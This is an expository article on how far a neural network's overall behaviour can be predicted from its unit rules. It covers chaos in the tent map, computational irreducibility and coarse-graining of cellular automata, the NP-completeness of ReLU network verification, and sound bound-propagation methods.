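# Predicting a Neural Network's Overall Behaviour from the Rules of Its Units

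## Units, wiring and four ways to know what a network will do

An artificial neural network is a system of many simple computing elements, called units, joined by connections of different strengths. Most current artificial intelligence runs on such networks, and neuroscientists use close relatives of them to model brain circuits. Each unit takes in numbers from the units wired to it, combines them by a fixed formula and passes one number on. Anyone with a network's computer file can look up every formula and connection strength. For some networks, this is enough to know what the whole network will do. For others, predicting this takes an enormous amount of computing, and for some questions about some networks, no general method of answering exists. The units are about equally simple in all these cases, so the difference must come from how they connect.

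In the standard setup the connection from unit j to unit i carries a number, its weight, written w_ij. Unit i multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, often adds a constant of its own (the bias, b_i), and applies a fixed function f to the sum:

next value of unit i = f(w_i1·a_1 + w_i2·a_2 + … + b_i)

Here a_1, a_2 and so on are the current values of the units that feed unit i. This formula is the unit's local rule. The network's state is the list of all its units' values at one moment, and applying the local rules to one state gives the next. Franklin and Garzon (1989), in *Global Dynamics in Neural Networks*, call the resulting map from states to states global dynamics.

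Two common choices of f are the ReLU (rectified linear unit) and the threshold function. The ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The threshold function returns 1 if the sum reaches a set level and 0 if it does not. The ReLU's bend and the threshold function's jump matter because a network whose units only added and multiplied by constants could be reduced to a single weighted sum, whatever its size.

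A network's wiring can be feed-forward or recurrent. A feed-forward network has no loops, so values enter at one end, pass through the units once and come out at the other end. A recurrent network has loops, so its state at one step feeds into the next and it can run indefinitely. For a fixed number of steps, unrolling converts a recurrent network into a feed-forward one. For ten steps, this means writing out ten copies of the network and connecting each copy to the next in place of the loops. The resulting feed-forward network has ten times as many units and the same ten-step behaviour. Unrolling does not give a finite network for questions about what a recurrent network will eventually do, or whether it will ever do a particular thing.

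### The tent map

A recurrent network can be very small. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, feed it to two ReLU units, one of them with a bias of −1/2, and combine their outputs:

T(x) = m(ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1/2))

The constant m, the gain, lies between 0 and 2. Below the midpoint the unit with the bias outputs zero and the formula reduces to mx. Above the midpoint it reduces to m(1 − x). The graph is therefore a straight line that climbs from zero at the left edge to a height of m/2 over the midpoint and then a straight line back down to zero at the right edge, like a ridge tent seen from the front, and mathematicians call T the tent map. Since the peak never rises above 1, each output can serve as the next input, and that closes the loop. Three steps from x = 0.7 take a minute by hand:

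| Gain m | x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1/2) | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.192 |
| 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.1536 |

With a gain of 0.8 the value is clearly decaying, but with a gain of 2 it jumps about, and the three numbers are little help in predicting its value at step fifty.

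### When the units update

Local rules and weights do not quite fix the behaviour of a recurrent network. For example, two threshold units might each have a weight of −1 from the other and a switching level of −1/2. Each unit comes on if the other was off, because the sum is then 0, which reaches the level, and goes off if the other was on, because the sum is then −1, which does not.

Each unit turns on if the other is off, and off if the other is on. If both start off, in the state (0,0), and update together, both turn on, then both turn off, and the network alternates between (0,0) and (1,1) forever. If they update one at a time, the first turns on and the second stays off, so the network settles at (1,0) or (0,1), depending on which unit updates first. Neither of these two states changes under either schedule, but the schedule determines whether a network that starts at (0,0) reaches one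 of them. Predicting what a recurrent network will do from its rules therefore requires including the update schedule among those rules.

### Running, shortcut, proof and estimate

"Predicting the network" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about whether networks are predictable are often disagreeing about which meaning is in question.

The simplest way to find out what a network will do is to run it on an input, applying the local rules and reading off the result. This takes roughly one multiplication per connection per step, and it works for any deterministic network as long as the starting state is exact. However, a run only shows what the network does with that one input, for as many steps as the run lasted.

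A shortcut reaches the same result as running every step, with less work. In the tent map with gain 0.8, the value is at most 0.4 after one step, so it stays on the left slope of the tent, where each step multiplies it by 0.8. The value after n steps is therefore 0.8ⁿ times the smaller of x and 1 − x, and a pocket calculator gives step one thousand as quickly as step three. Gain 2 also has a shortcut. The value after n steps is the distance from 2ⁿx to the nearest even whole number. For x = 0.7 and n = 3, that is the distance from 5.6 to 6, which is 0.4, as in the table.

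A proof covers every input at once. The smaller of x and 1 − x is never more than 1/2, so with gain 0.8 the value after n steps is at most 0.8ⁿ/2, and from step 18 onwards it is below 0.01 for every starting point. No number of runs could establish that, because there are infinitely many starting points. With gain 2, no proof can show that every run ends the same way, because 0 stays at 0, 2/3 stays at 2/3, and 0.4 alternates with 0.8.

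An estimate gives an average or a probability instead of predicting a single run. At gain 2, if the starting point is picked evenly at random from 0 to 1, the values stay evenly spread after every step, because the points that land in any given interval come from two intervals half as wide, one under each slope. The average is therefore 1/2 and the chance of a value above 0.9 is one in ten at every step. Single runs are harder to predict because small errors grow. Starting at 0.701 instead of 0.7 gives 0.392 after three steps instead of 0.4, an error eight times the original one, and the error keeps doubling. This sensitivity is characteristic of chaos. Someone who knows the start to three decimals can say almost nothing about step fifty of that run, but can still calculate the probabilities for a random start exactly.

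So a deterministic rule guarantees only that the system can be run from an exact start. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) separates three reasons why a deterministic system may still defeat prediction. Nearby starting points may lead to distant outcomes, which makes runs from an inexact start unreliable. A question about the system may be undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case, which rules out a general method of proof. Or there may be no shortcut to the system's later states that is faster than running it. The first obstacle can occur without the third, as in the tent map with gain 2, which is sensitive to its starting point but has a shortcut in exact arithmetic.

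### Derivable only by simulation

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's starting conditions and the rule for how its small parts change, but can be derived only by simulating the system. He contrasts this with stronger doctrines in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from the parts, and finds those "uncomfortably like magic".

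Bedau's main example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, meaning a grid of identical cells that all follow one rule about their neighbours. Each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. The Game of Life can also be written as a recurrent neural network. If each cell scores 2 for every living neighbour and 1 for being alive itself, it will be alive at the next step exactly when its score is 5, 6 or 7. Two threshold units per cell can test that, one switching on at 5 and the other at 8. In the opposite direction, Franklin and Garzon proved that the dynamics of a network whose values come from a finite set correspond to those of a cellular automaton under certain conditions, chiefly a regular grid, identical units and the same pattern of weights everywhere. Results about cellular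 automata are therefore evidence about neural networks, at least very regular ones.

The R pentomino, a starting pattern in Life with five living cells, throws off debris and moving fragments for a long time before stabilising after 1103 steps. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. Some questions about Life can be answered without a run (a grid of only dead cells will never produce anything), and others can be answered with estimates. Bedau considers whether a grid will quickly produce a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally. For most starting grids nobody can tell in advance, but enough runs from random grids show quite accurately how often it happens. No proof procedure can settle every case, because Life can imitate any computer and it is undecidable whether an arbitrary grid ever stabilises.

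Bedau insists that weak emergence is a fact about the system, not about human ignorance, because even a being with unlimited calculating speed "would still need to simulate". *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others that a definition based on what people can or cannot derive concerns only knowledge, and it offers a metaphysical reading in reply. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) gives a formal version in which the claim about the unlimited calculator is true or false depending on which formal theories the calculator may use.

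The claim that no shortcut exists is also meaningful only for an infinite family of questions, such as the state after n steps for every n. For any single fact, a program that prints the answer is a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye make this point about finite computations in general, and it applies to the R pentomino, where a program that prints 1103 is faster than the simulation.

### What is known about shortcuts

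In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram put the claim in that form and called it computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if finding its state after n steps takes n steps of simulation or an equivalent amount of work. Wolfram's test cases were the 256 elementary cellular automata, single rows of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ rules, numbered 0 to 255. Wolfram conjectured that most of the complicated-looking ones are irreducible. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) remarks that Wolfram does not seem to say whether this means that no shortcut exists or that none is known.

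How complicated a pattern looks is a poor guide to whether it can be predicted without simulating every step. A pattern that starts from one black cell can widen by a cell on each side at every step, so simulating n rows takes about n² cell updates. Rule 158 produces an intricate triangle, but Zwirn and Delahaye point out that its odd rows are always 111 followed by repetitions of 0011, and its even rows are repetitions of 1110 with a final 1. Row one million can therefore be written down without the rows before it, in time proportional to its length. They find a similar shortcut for rule 90, but nobody had found one for rule 30, whose triangle looks random.

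Zwirn and Delahaye call a system computationally irreducible if every method of computing its states follows nearly the same path as the system itself. If the definition required exactly the same states, a method that passed through slightly altered copies of them would count as a shortcut, which is absurd. To make "nearly" precise, let f(n) be the state after n steps. An enumerating machine for f is a program that writes down f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, on its way to f(n). Let t(n) be the time the fastest such program needs. An approximation to an enumerating machine writes down other data r_1, r_2 and so on. A fixed second program recovers each f(i) from r_i, in a time that becomes negligible compared with t(n)/n, the average time per step. The function f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n is such an approximation.

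They then prove that no program for an irreducible function can be faster than the fastest enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. Any program for f is by definition an approximation, so one can interrupt it at each r_i, use the second program to write down the true f(i), and let it continue. The modified program is an enumerating machine, so it needs at least about t(n) time. Since the interruptions add a negligible amount of time in total, the original program also needs at least about t(n).

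This theorem has no proven example. Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the factorials, the nth prime number and the powers of two written in base ten, but leave them all as open problems. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, still described the existence of any irreducible function as unproved. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023), however, claims that it is straightforward to prove that every computation able to imitate all others is irreducible. The disagreement seems to come from the definitions. Zwirn and Delahaye derive, from a standard theorem about computing time, that nobody can speed up a universal machine (one that runs any program given to it) by more than a modest logarithmic factor across all its programs. That rules out a shortcut that works for everything the machine might run. It doesn't settle whether one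 particular run, such as rule 110 from a single black cell, has a shortcut, which is usually what someone with a particular network wants to know.

### Asking for less detail

Most people who want a prediction do not want the value of every cell. In 2006 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld used this observation to reply to Wolfram in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They group the cells into blocks of N and choose a projection, a rule that turns each block into one coarse cell and discards information. The projection is a valid coarse-graining if there is a simpler automaton for which running the original for N steps and then projecting gives the same row as projecting first and running the simpler automaton for one step. Checking the finite set of strings of 3N cells is enough, because if the condition holds for all of them,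 it holds for every starting row and for all time.

Rule 146 shows how much this can achieve. Its behaviour looks random. A cell becomes black if all three cells it depends on were black, or if the only black one was the left or right neighbour. Suppose we group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all its cells are black. Checking the combinations by hand shows that three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, five from seven, and seven from nine. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbouring blocks were black before. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, under which a black region surrounded by white shrinks steadily until it disappears. This makes the fate of wide black regions under rule 146 easy to predict, although the fine detail may be as hard to predict as ever.

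In this way Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The sixteen they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right exchanged, black and white exchanged, or both.

Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so that example alone does not answer Wolfram. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, but the only predictable simplification Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is nearly trivial, recording only that certain strings of cells never appear after the first few steps. Their better example is a universal automaton with fourteen cell states, designed by Albert and Culik, who left part of its rule table blank. When the blanks are filled so that a cell keeps its state, blocks of two cells project onto an automaton in which nothing ever changes, and this automaton still tracks three kinds of persistent structure in the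 original. An undecidable system can therefore have a predictable aspect that is not quite trivial. The aspect someone cares about may still not be predictable, because the system determines which projections are valid, as Israeli and Goldenfeld say themselves, and the observer can only choose from those.

Zenil and colleagues raise a different objection, that one cannot know without running the system whether such predictions will hold for all starting rows and any number of steps. This is a fair objection to patterns that somebody merely noticed in a few runs. It doesn't seem to apply to an exact coarse-graining, because the finite check establishes that the predictions always hold. The objection is stronger for rule 30, for which the method has yielded little.

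Finding a valid projection takes a lot of computation. There are 2 to the power 2ᴺ ways to project blocks of N cells onto two colours, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could search all of them only up to N = 4. Blocks of seven allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections, and trying them all at one millisecond each would take about 10²⁸ years. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a search that abandons a partial projection as soon as it breaks the condition, and covered every pair of elementary rules up to N = 7 on a laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all at block sizes 5 and 6, but still found none for the same sixteen rules.

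Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would allow these to be coarse-grained too. The table for a block of N cells grows enormously with N but contains no more information than the original eight-line rule, so it must have many regularities, and in their numerical experiments regular tables were the ones that admitted projections. *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata* (Magiera and Dzwinel, 2014) likewise found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. This evidence is experimental, and some of it concerns nearly empty projections like the one found for rule 110. In 2020 Song and Grochow still listed it as an open question whether the sixteen can be coarse-grained at all, and they knew of no way to prove that a given rule cannot be.

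## Checking every input of a feed-forward network exactly, and why it is hard

A feed-forward network finishes after one pass, so it has no later states to predict with a shortcut, and running it on one input takes little compute. Proving something about all its inputs takes much more. There are infinitely many inputs, but in a ReLU network they fall into finitely many groups, and one short calculation can check a whole group.

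### One linear formula for each on/off pattern

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, each unit acts linearly, so the network computes one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Inputs that turn on the same units form a region with flat sides, because a unit switches where a weighted sum crosses zero. The network's function is therefore piecewise linear, made of flat pieces joined at their edges.

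The computer scientist Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two small networks with the same wiring. One of them computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The other has less tidy weights, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

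For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, which looks like the larger input with a small error. Working through the patterns shows whether that is right. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 10. Three units have eight conceivable patterns, but apart from the corner (0, 0) only three of them occur in this square:

| Part of the square | Units on | Output | Largest output |
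|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ at least x₁ | h₁, h₂ | 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07 | 10.042 at (0, 10) |
| x₂ between about 0.09x₁ and x₁ | h₁, h₂, h₃ | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 | 10.011 at (10, 0.88) |
| x₂ below about 0.09x₁ | h₁, h₃ | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 | 10.853 at (10, 0) |

The network nearly computes the larger input in most of the square, but not in the thin wedge where h₂ is off. None of the three test inputs fell in that wedge. Each entry in the last column comes from solving a linear program, which means finding the largest value of a linear formula over a region with flat sides. Linear programs are easy to solve, even with thousands of variables.

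The general verification question is whether a network maps any input in a given region to an output in a forbidden region, where linear inequalities describe both regions. In the example, the input region is the square. If the forbidden outputs are those above 10.5, the answer is yes, because the input (10, 0) produces one. When the answer is no, the calculation amounts to a proof that no input in the region produces a forbidden output.

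Many practical questions fit this form. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) gives the example of robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input can change a network's decision. If each input number may move up or down by at most a fixed amount, the input region is a box around the original data point, and the forbidden region contains the outputs that count as a wrong decision.

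### How many pieces there can be

The tent map shows how quickly the pieces multiply. Unrolling it for k steps at gain 2 gives a feed-forward network made of k copies of the map, with two units each. One copy has two linear pieces. On each piece the output covers the full range from 0 to 1, so it crosses the next copy's switching point at 1/2 exactly once, and every further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies have 20 units and 1,024 pieces, and thirty copies have 60 units and more than a billion pieces. If the 20 units were in a single layer, they could produce at most 21 pieces, because each unit would bend the graph at only one point.

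More inputs also allow more pieces. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line, and 100 lines can cut a plane into as many as 5,051 regions. With ten inputs, 100 units can produce about 19 trillion regions. In general, the maximum number grows roughly like nᵈ for n units and d inputs. Each later layer can then cut these regions up again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of about nᴸᵈ regions for a network with L hidden layers (the layers of ReLU units between input and output). Depth and the number of inputs are both in the exponent, while the width n is only in the base.

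This is only an upper limit. A network of any size has just one piece if all its weights are zero. The number of pieces to check also depends on the input region. Suppose we want to know whether stacked tent maps can output more than 0.9 for an input between 0.7 and 0.701. With three copies, the whole interval lies on one piece and the outputs run from 0.392 to 0.4, so they can't exceed 0.9. With ten copies, the interval overlaps only two of the 1,024 pieces, but these meet at 717/1024, where the output is 1, so the output can exceed 0.9.

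A question about a network can be easy to answer even when the network has a huge number of linear pieces. A stack of k tent maps has 2ᵏ pieces, but it never outputs more than 1 for an input between 0 and 1, because each tent map sends numbers in that range to numbers in the same range. This short argument covers all the pieces at once.

### Searching through the patterns

Froese and colleagues describe the most direct exact method. It goes through the network layer by layer, splitting each region where a unit in the next layer switches, discarding the empty parts and keeping the linear formula for each of the rest. It then solves a linear program in each region for each condition the output must meet. The running time is about the number of regions times a modest factor, so the method is practical only for networks with few inputs and few layers.

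Most exact solvers try to avoid listing every region. For a unit with sum z and output y, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. The solver picks one of these cases for one unit after another and checks each time whether all the linear conditions can still hold together. If they can't, it rejects every pattern that contains those choices. In Bollig's network, if h₂ and h₃ are both off, the only input left in the square is the corner (0, 0), where the output is 0.07. A solver looking for outputs above 10.5 can therefore reject both patterns with h₂ and h₃ off without considering h₁.

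The same choice also fits the format of mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, spell out the translation. It splits the sum into a positive part y and a negative part s, and adds a switch t that must be 0 or 1:

z = y − s, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − t) and s ≤ M·t

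Here M is a constant at least as large as the sum's greatest possible absolute value. If t = 0, then s must be 0, so y = z and the unit is on. If t = 1, then y must be 0 and the unit is off. General-purpose optimisation software can then solve the translated problem. The translation needs a suitable M for every unit, and one is guaranteed to exist only if the input region is bounded. Methods that compute narrow limits for each unit in advance therefore help exact solvers as well.

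The best-known early solver is Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs. Reluplex lets the recorded input and output of a ReLU unit disagree temporarily, then tries to repair the mismatch. It splits the unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in which 45 small networks use the positions and speeds of two aircraft to produce advice on whether to turn. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. That gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Reluplex still settled most of the safety questions, some in minutes and some in days. Later exact solvers include Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

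### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Katz and colleagues also argued that the verification question is NP-complete. This means that every yes answer has evidence that someone can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It also means that a polynomial-time method for verification would give one for every other problem with such evidence, including thousands that people have tried to solve quickly for decades. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof but saw no reason to doubt the conclusion.

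Katz and colleagues proposed the offending input itself as evidence for a yes answer, since anyone can run the network on it. But they had not ruled out that every offending input has so many digits that writing one down takes too long. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the units, which needs only one bit per unit. Given the pattern, a linear program can determine whether a suitable input exists. In their 2022 version, they add that if any offending input exists, a reasonably short one does too, because a linear program with a solution always has one of moderate length.

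The other half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. If we can rewrite every 3-SAT formula as a verification question of similar size, then a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

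Most of the translation is simple. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with terms a, b and c, the expression ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if none is. But a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 1/2, every term is also 1/2, so the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause appears to hold, even if the formula is contradictory.

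Katz and colleagues had included units meant to exclude such fractions, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these let every value between 0 and 1 through. Their replacement is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which between 0 and 1 is the tent map with gain 1 turned upside down. It is zero at 0 and at 1 and negative everywhere in between.

The construction needs only one hidden layer. For a formula with v variables, the network's output is the sum of the two ReLU terms above for each variable, minus the clause expression for each clause. The variable terms add up to at most v/2, and they reach v/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The clause expressions can only lower the total, and they leave it unchanged only if every clause holds. So the output reaches v/2 somewhere in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with four variables and three clauses needs eleven hidden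 units.

Deciding whether any input makes a network produce an unsafe output is NP-complete, so proving that none does is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this hardness for checking whether the output of a network with one hidden layer stays below a given limit. The result holds for any limit and for any input region that isn't completely flat.

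Other ways of simplifying the network don't help much either. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays just as hard when every weight and bias is zero, a fixed negative value or a fixed positive value. According to Froese and colleagues, telling whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if they may have many layers. Bournez and colleagues show that verification is NP-complete even for feed-forward networks with at most four units per layer. Limiting both the number of inputs and the number of layers does help, because the number of regions is then at most a fixed power of the width. Limiting the number of ReLU units also helps, since r units have at most 2ʳ patterns.

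### Smooth units and rounded numbers

This approach depends on each unit's function being made of linear pieces. Some networks instead use smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises gradually from 0 to 1, or the similar function tanh. These functions have no linear pieces, so there is no pattern to fix that would leave a linear problem.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that exact verification of networks with these functions is decidable if and only if some procedure can decide every statement about the real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such a procedure exists, and the question is still open. So nobody knows whether any exact method exists for such networks, however slow.

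A small tolerance removes this obstacle. In the version that Bournez and colleagues use, the answer must be yes if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region, and no if every output stays more than 2δ away. If the closest output falls between these distances, either answer is acceptable. With this tolerance, verification is NP-complete for tanh, the sigmoid and most other common smooth functions, even if no layer has more than six units. The tolerance seems acceptable for most practical purposes, since few people would trust a network that misses a forbidden output by a billionth.

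Quantised networks store their numbers as small integers, often with eight bits each, so they have only finitely many possible inputs. In principle one can run them all, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey. Rounding also breaks the flat pieces into tiny steps, so an answer about the real-number network may be wrong for the rounded one.

For example, ten stacked tent maps output 1 for the input 717/1024 in exact arithmetic, but that number doesn't fit into eight binary places. Every input that does fit is a multiple of 1/256. The network outputs the distance from 2¹⁰ times its input to the nearest even number, and 2¹⁰ times a multiple of 1/256 is a multiple of 4, so the eight-bit version outputs 0 for every input.

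### What the worst case leaves open

NP-completeness describes a whole family of questions and depends on the hardest of them, so a particular trained network may still be easy to check, especially over a small input region in which most of its units never switch. The networks in the proof are built to encode logic puzzles, unlike networks trained for practical tasks such as steering an aircraft. Sälzer and Lange argue correctly that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness, such as having a hidden layer and weights of both signs, but meeting these conditions only places a network in the family and doesn't show that the network itself is hard to check.

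Sälzer and Lange report that all known exact methods scale badly to the large networks typically used in real applications. NP-completeness makes it unsurprising that nobody has found a method that is always fast, but it doesn't determine how long a particular network will take to check.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness ties verification to 3-SAT but does not determine how long 3-SAT takes. For more than twenty years, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0. In October 2026, two AI systems refuted it. OpenAI released a faster algorithm with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input.

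The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is at most a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c.

The lower bounds of Froese and colleagues for verification are among the results that lose their support. They had translated into a network the problem of choosing one person from each of k groups so that all k know each other. The network has one hidden layer and k inputs, and its output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a choice exists and stays at least 1 lower if not. Under the hypothesis, any method for this problem needs time that grows roughly like the number of people to a power proportional to k. It followed that no method could verify networks with d inputs much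 faster than nᵈ, so going through the regions one by one was essentially the best approach. Froese and colleagues also had a similar bound for the number of layers.

Neither bound is known to be false. As Fortnow points out, the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. But the hypothesis no longer rules out a much faster method for networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues also proved a weaker kind of hardness that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A method whose exponent didn't grow with the number of inputs would give a method for finding the k people whose exponent didn't grow with k, and the new 3-SAT algorithms don't provide such a method.

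The proofs of NP-completeness do not depend on the hypothesis, so they remain valid. The P versus NP question is whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. It was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon.

OpenAI's algorithm will probably not make verifying networks noticeably faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the 3-SAT solvers already in use. Fortnow also notes that it gives nothing new for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too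 many variables. The same is likely true of verification, since a logical formula for a network must encode the arithmetic of every unit bit by bit.

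## Proving limits on the output without trying every case

An exact solver works through a network's on/off patterns because the network is linear on each of them. It often takes less computation to treat all the patterns together and compute a sound bound, which is a range certain to contain every output. If the range contains no forbidden outputs, the network cannot produce any, and the proof is complete without case-by-case work. If the range does contain forbidden outputs, the result is inconclusive, because the range may be too wide and the network may never produce them.

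### From intervals to straight lines

The cheapest sound bounds come from interval bound propagation. Each unit gets a lower and an upper limit, which follow from the limits of the units that feed it, so one pass through the network is enough. With gain 2 the tent map is

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

For x between 0 and 1, the first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1/2. The output is twice the first minus four times the second, so it must lie between −2 and 2. Its true range is 0 to 1. An output of 2 would need the first unit at 1, which requires x = 1, and the second at 0, which requires x ≤ 1/2. The interval calculation allows this because it treats the units as independent, even though both receive the same x. The error grows when units feed into further units, and after ten stacked tent maps the calculated interval runs from −2046 to 1024.

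Linear bounds keep x in the calculation by enclosing each unit's output between two straight lines. The first unit doesn't need them, because x is never negative and so ReLU(x) = x. The second unit's output, h, is 0 until x = 1/2 and then rises to 1/2 at x = 1. The line x/2 joins the two ends of this graph and is never below it, so h ≤ x/2. Substituting this into T = 2x − 4h gives T ≥ 2x − 2x = 0, which is the exact lower limit.

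The upper limit on T needs a line that is never above the graph of h. Every line a(x − 1/2) with a slope a between 0 and 1 qualifies, and it gives

T ≤ 2x − 4a(x − 1/2) = (2 − 4a)x + 2a

With a = 0, the right-hand side is 2x, which reaches 2 at x = 1. With a = 1, it is 2 − 2x, which reaches 2 at x = 0. Neither limit is better than the one from the interval. With a = 1/2, the x terms cancel and the limit is exactly 1.

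Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true statement, so a program can search for the best one without risking a false proof. A badly chosen slope only makes the bound looser. A method called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the unstable units (those that switch somewhere in the input region) at once, step by step, in whichever direction tightens the bound.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains how the substitution works backwards from the output in a deeper network. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. The program replaces each of those units with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, so that the output's limit becomes a linear formula in the layer before. It repeats this until the formula contains only the inputs, and the formula's largest value over a box of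 inputs is easy to compute. The lines depend on each unit's own limits, so the program must first bound every unit in the earlier layers, and a practical network can have millions of units.

Salman and colleagues show that several seemingly different methods are versions of this procedure. Fast-Lin and DeepZ give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which is the best choice for the tent map. CROWN and DeepPoly let the slopes differ and usually get tighter bounds.

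Applying optimised linear bounds to a stack of tent maps, one copy at a time, automatically proves that every output stays between 0 and 1.

### Why the bounds can stay loose

The tent map is a lucky case, and Bollig's exact network for the larger of two numbers is more typical. For inputs between 0 and 10, it reduces to x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −10 to 10, so the upper line for the unit is (x₁ − x₂ + 10)/2. This limits the output to at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 5, which is 15 when both inputs are 10, although the true maximum is 10. Adjusting slopes cannot help, because only the lower line has a free slope, and the upper line is already the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on this range.

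The upper line and the steepest and flattest lower lines enclose a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the unit's graph. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs.

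Salman and colleagues measured how much this matters for image classifiers. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds the triangle allows, on networks trained in several ways, and found the largest change to every pixel that those bounds could prove harmless. It was only slightly larger than the change a fast existing method could prove harmless. The smallest harmful change that an attack could find was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change proved harmless. An attack can miss smaller harmful changes, which could explain part of that gap, but a large gap also remained when they compared the bounds with exact answers. They called the limit a convex relaxation barrier.

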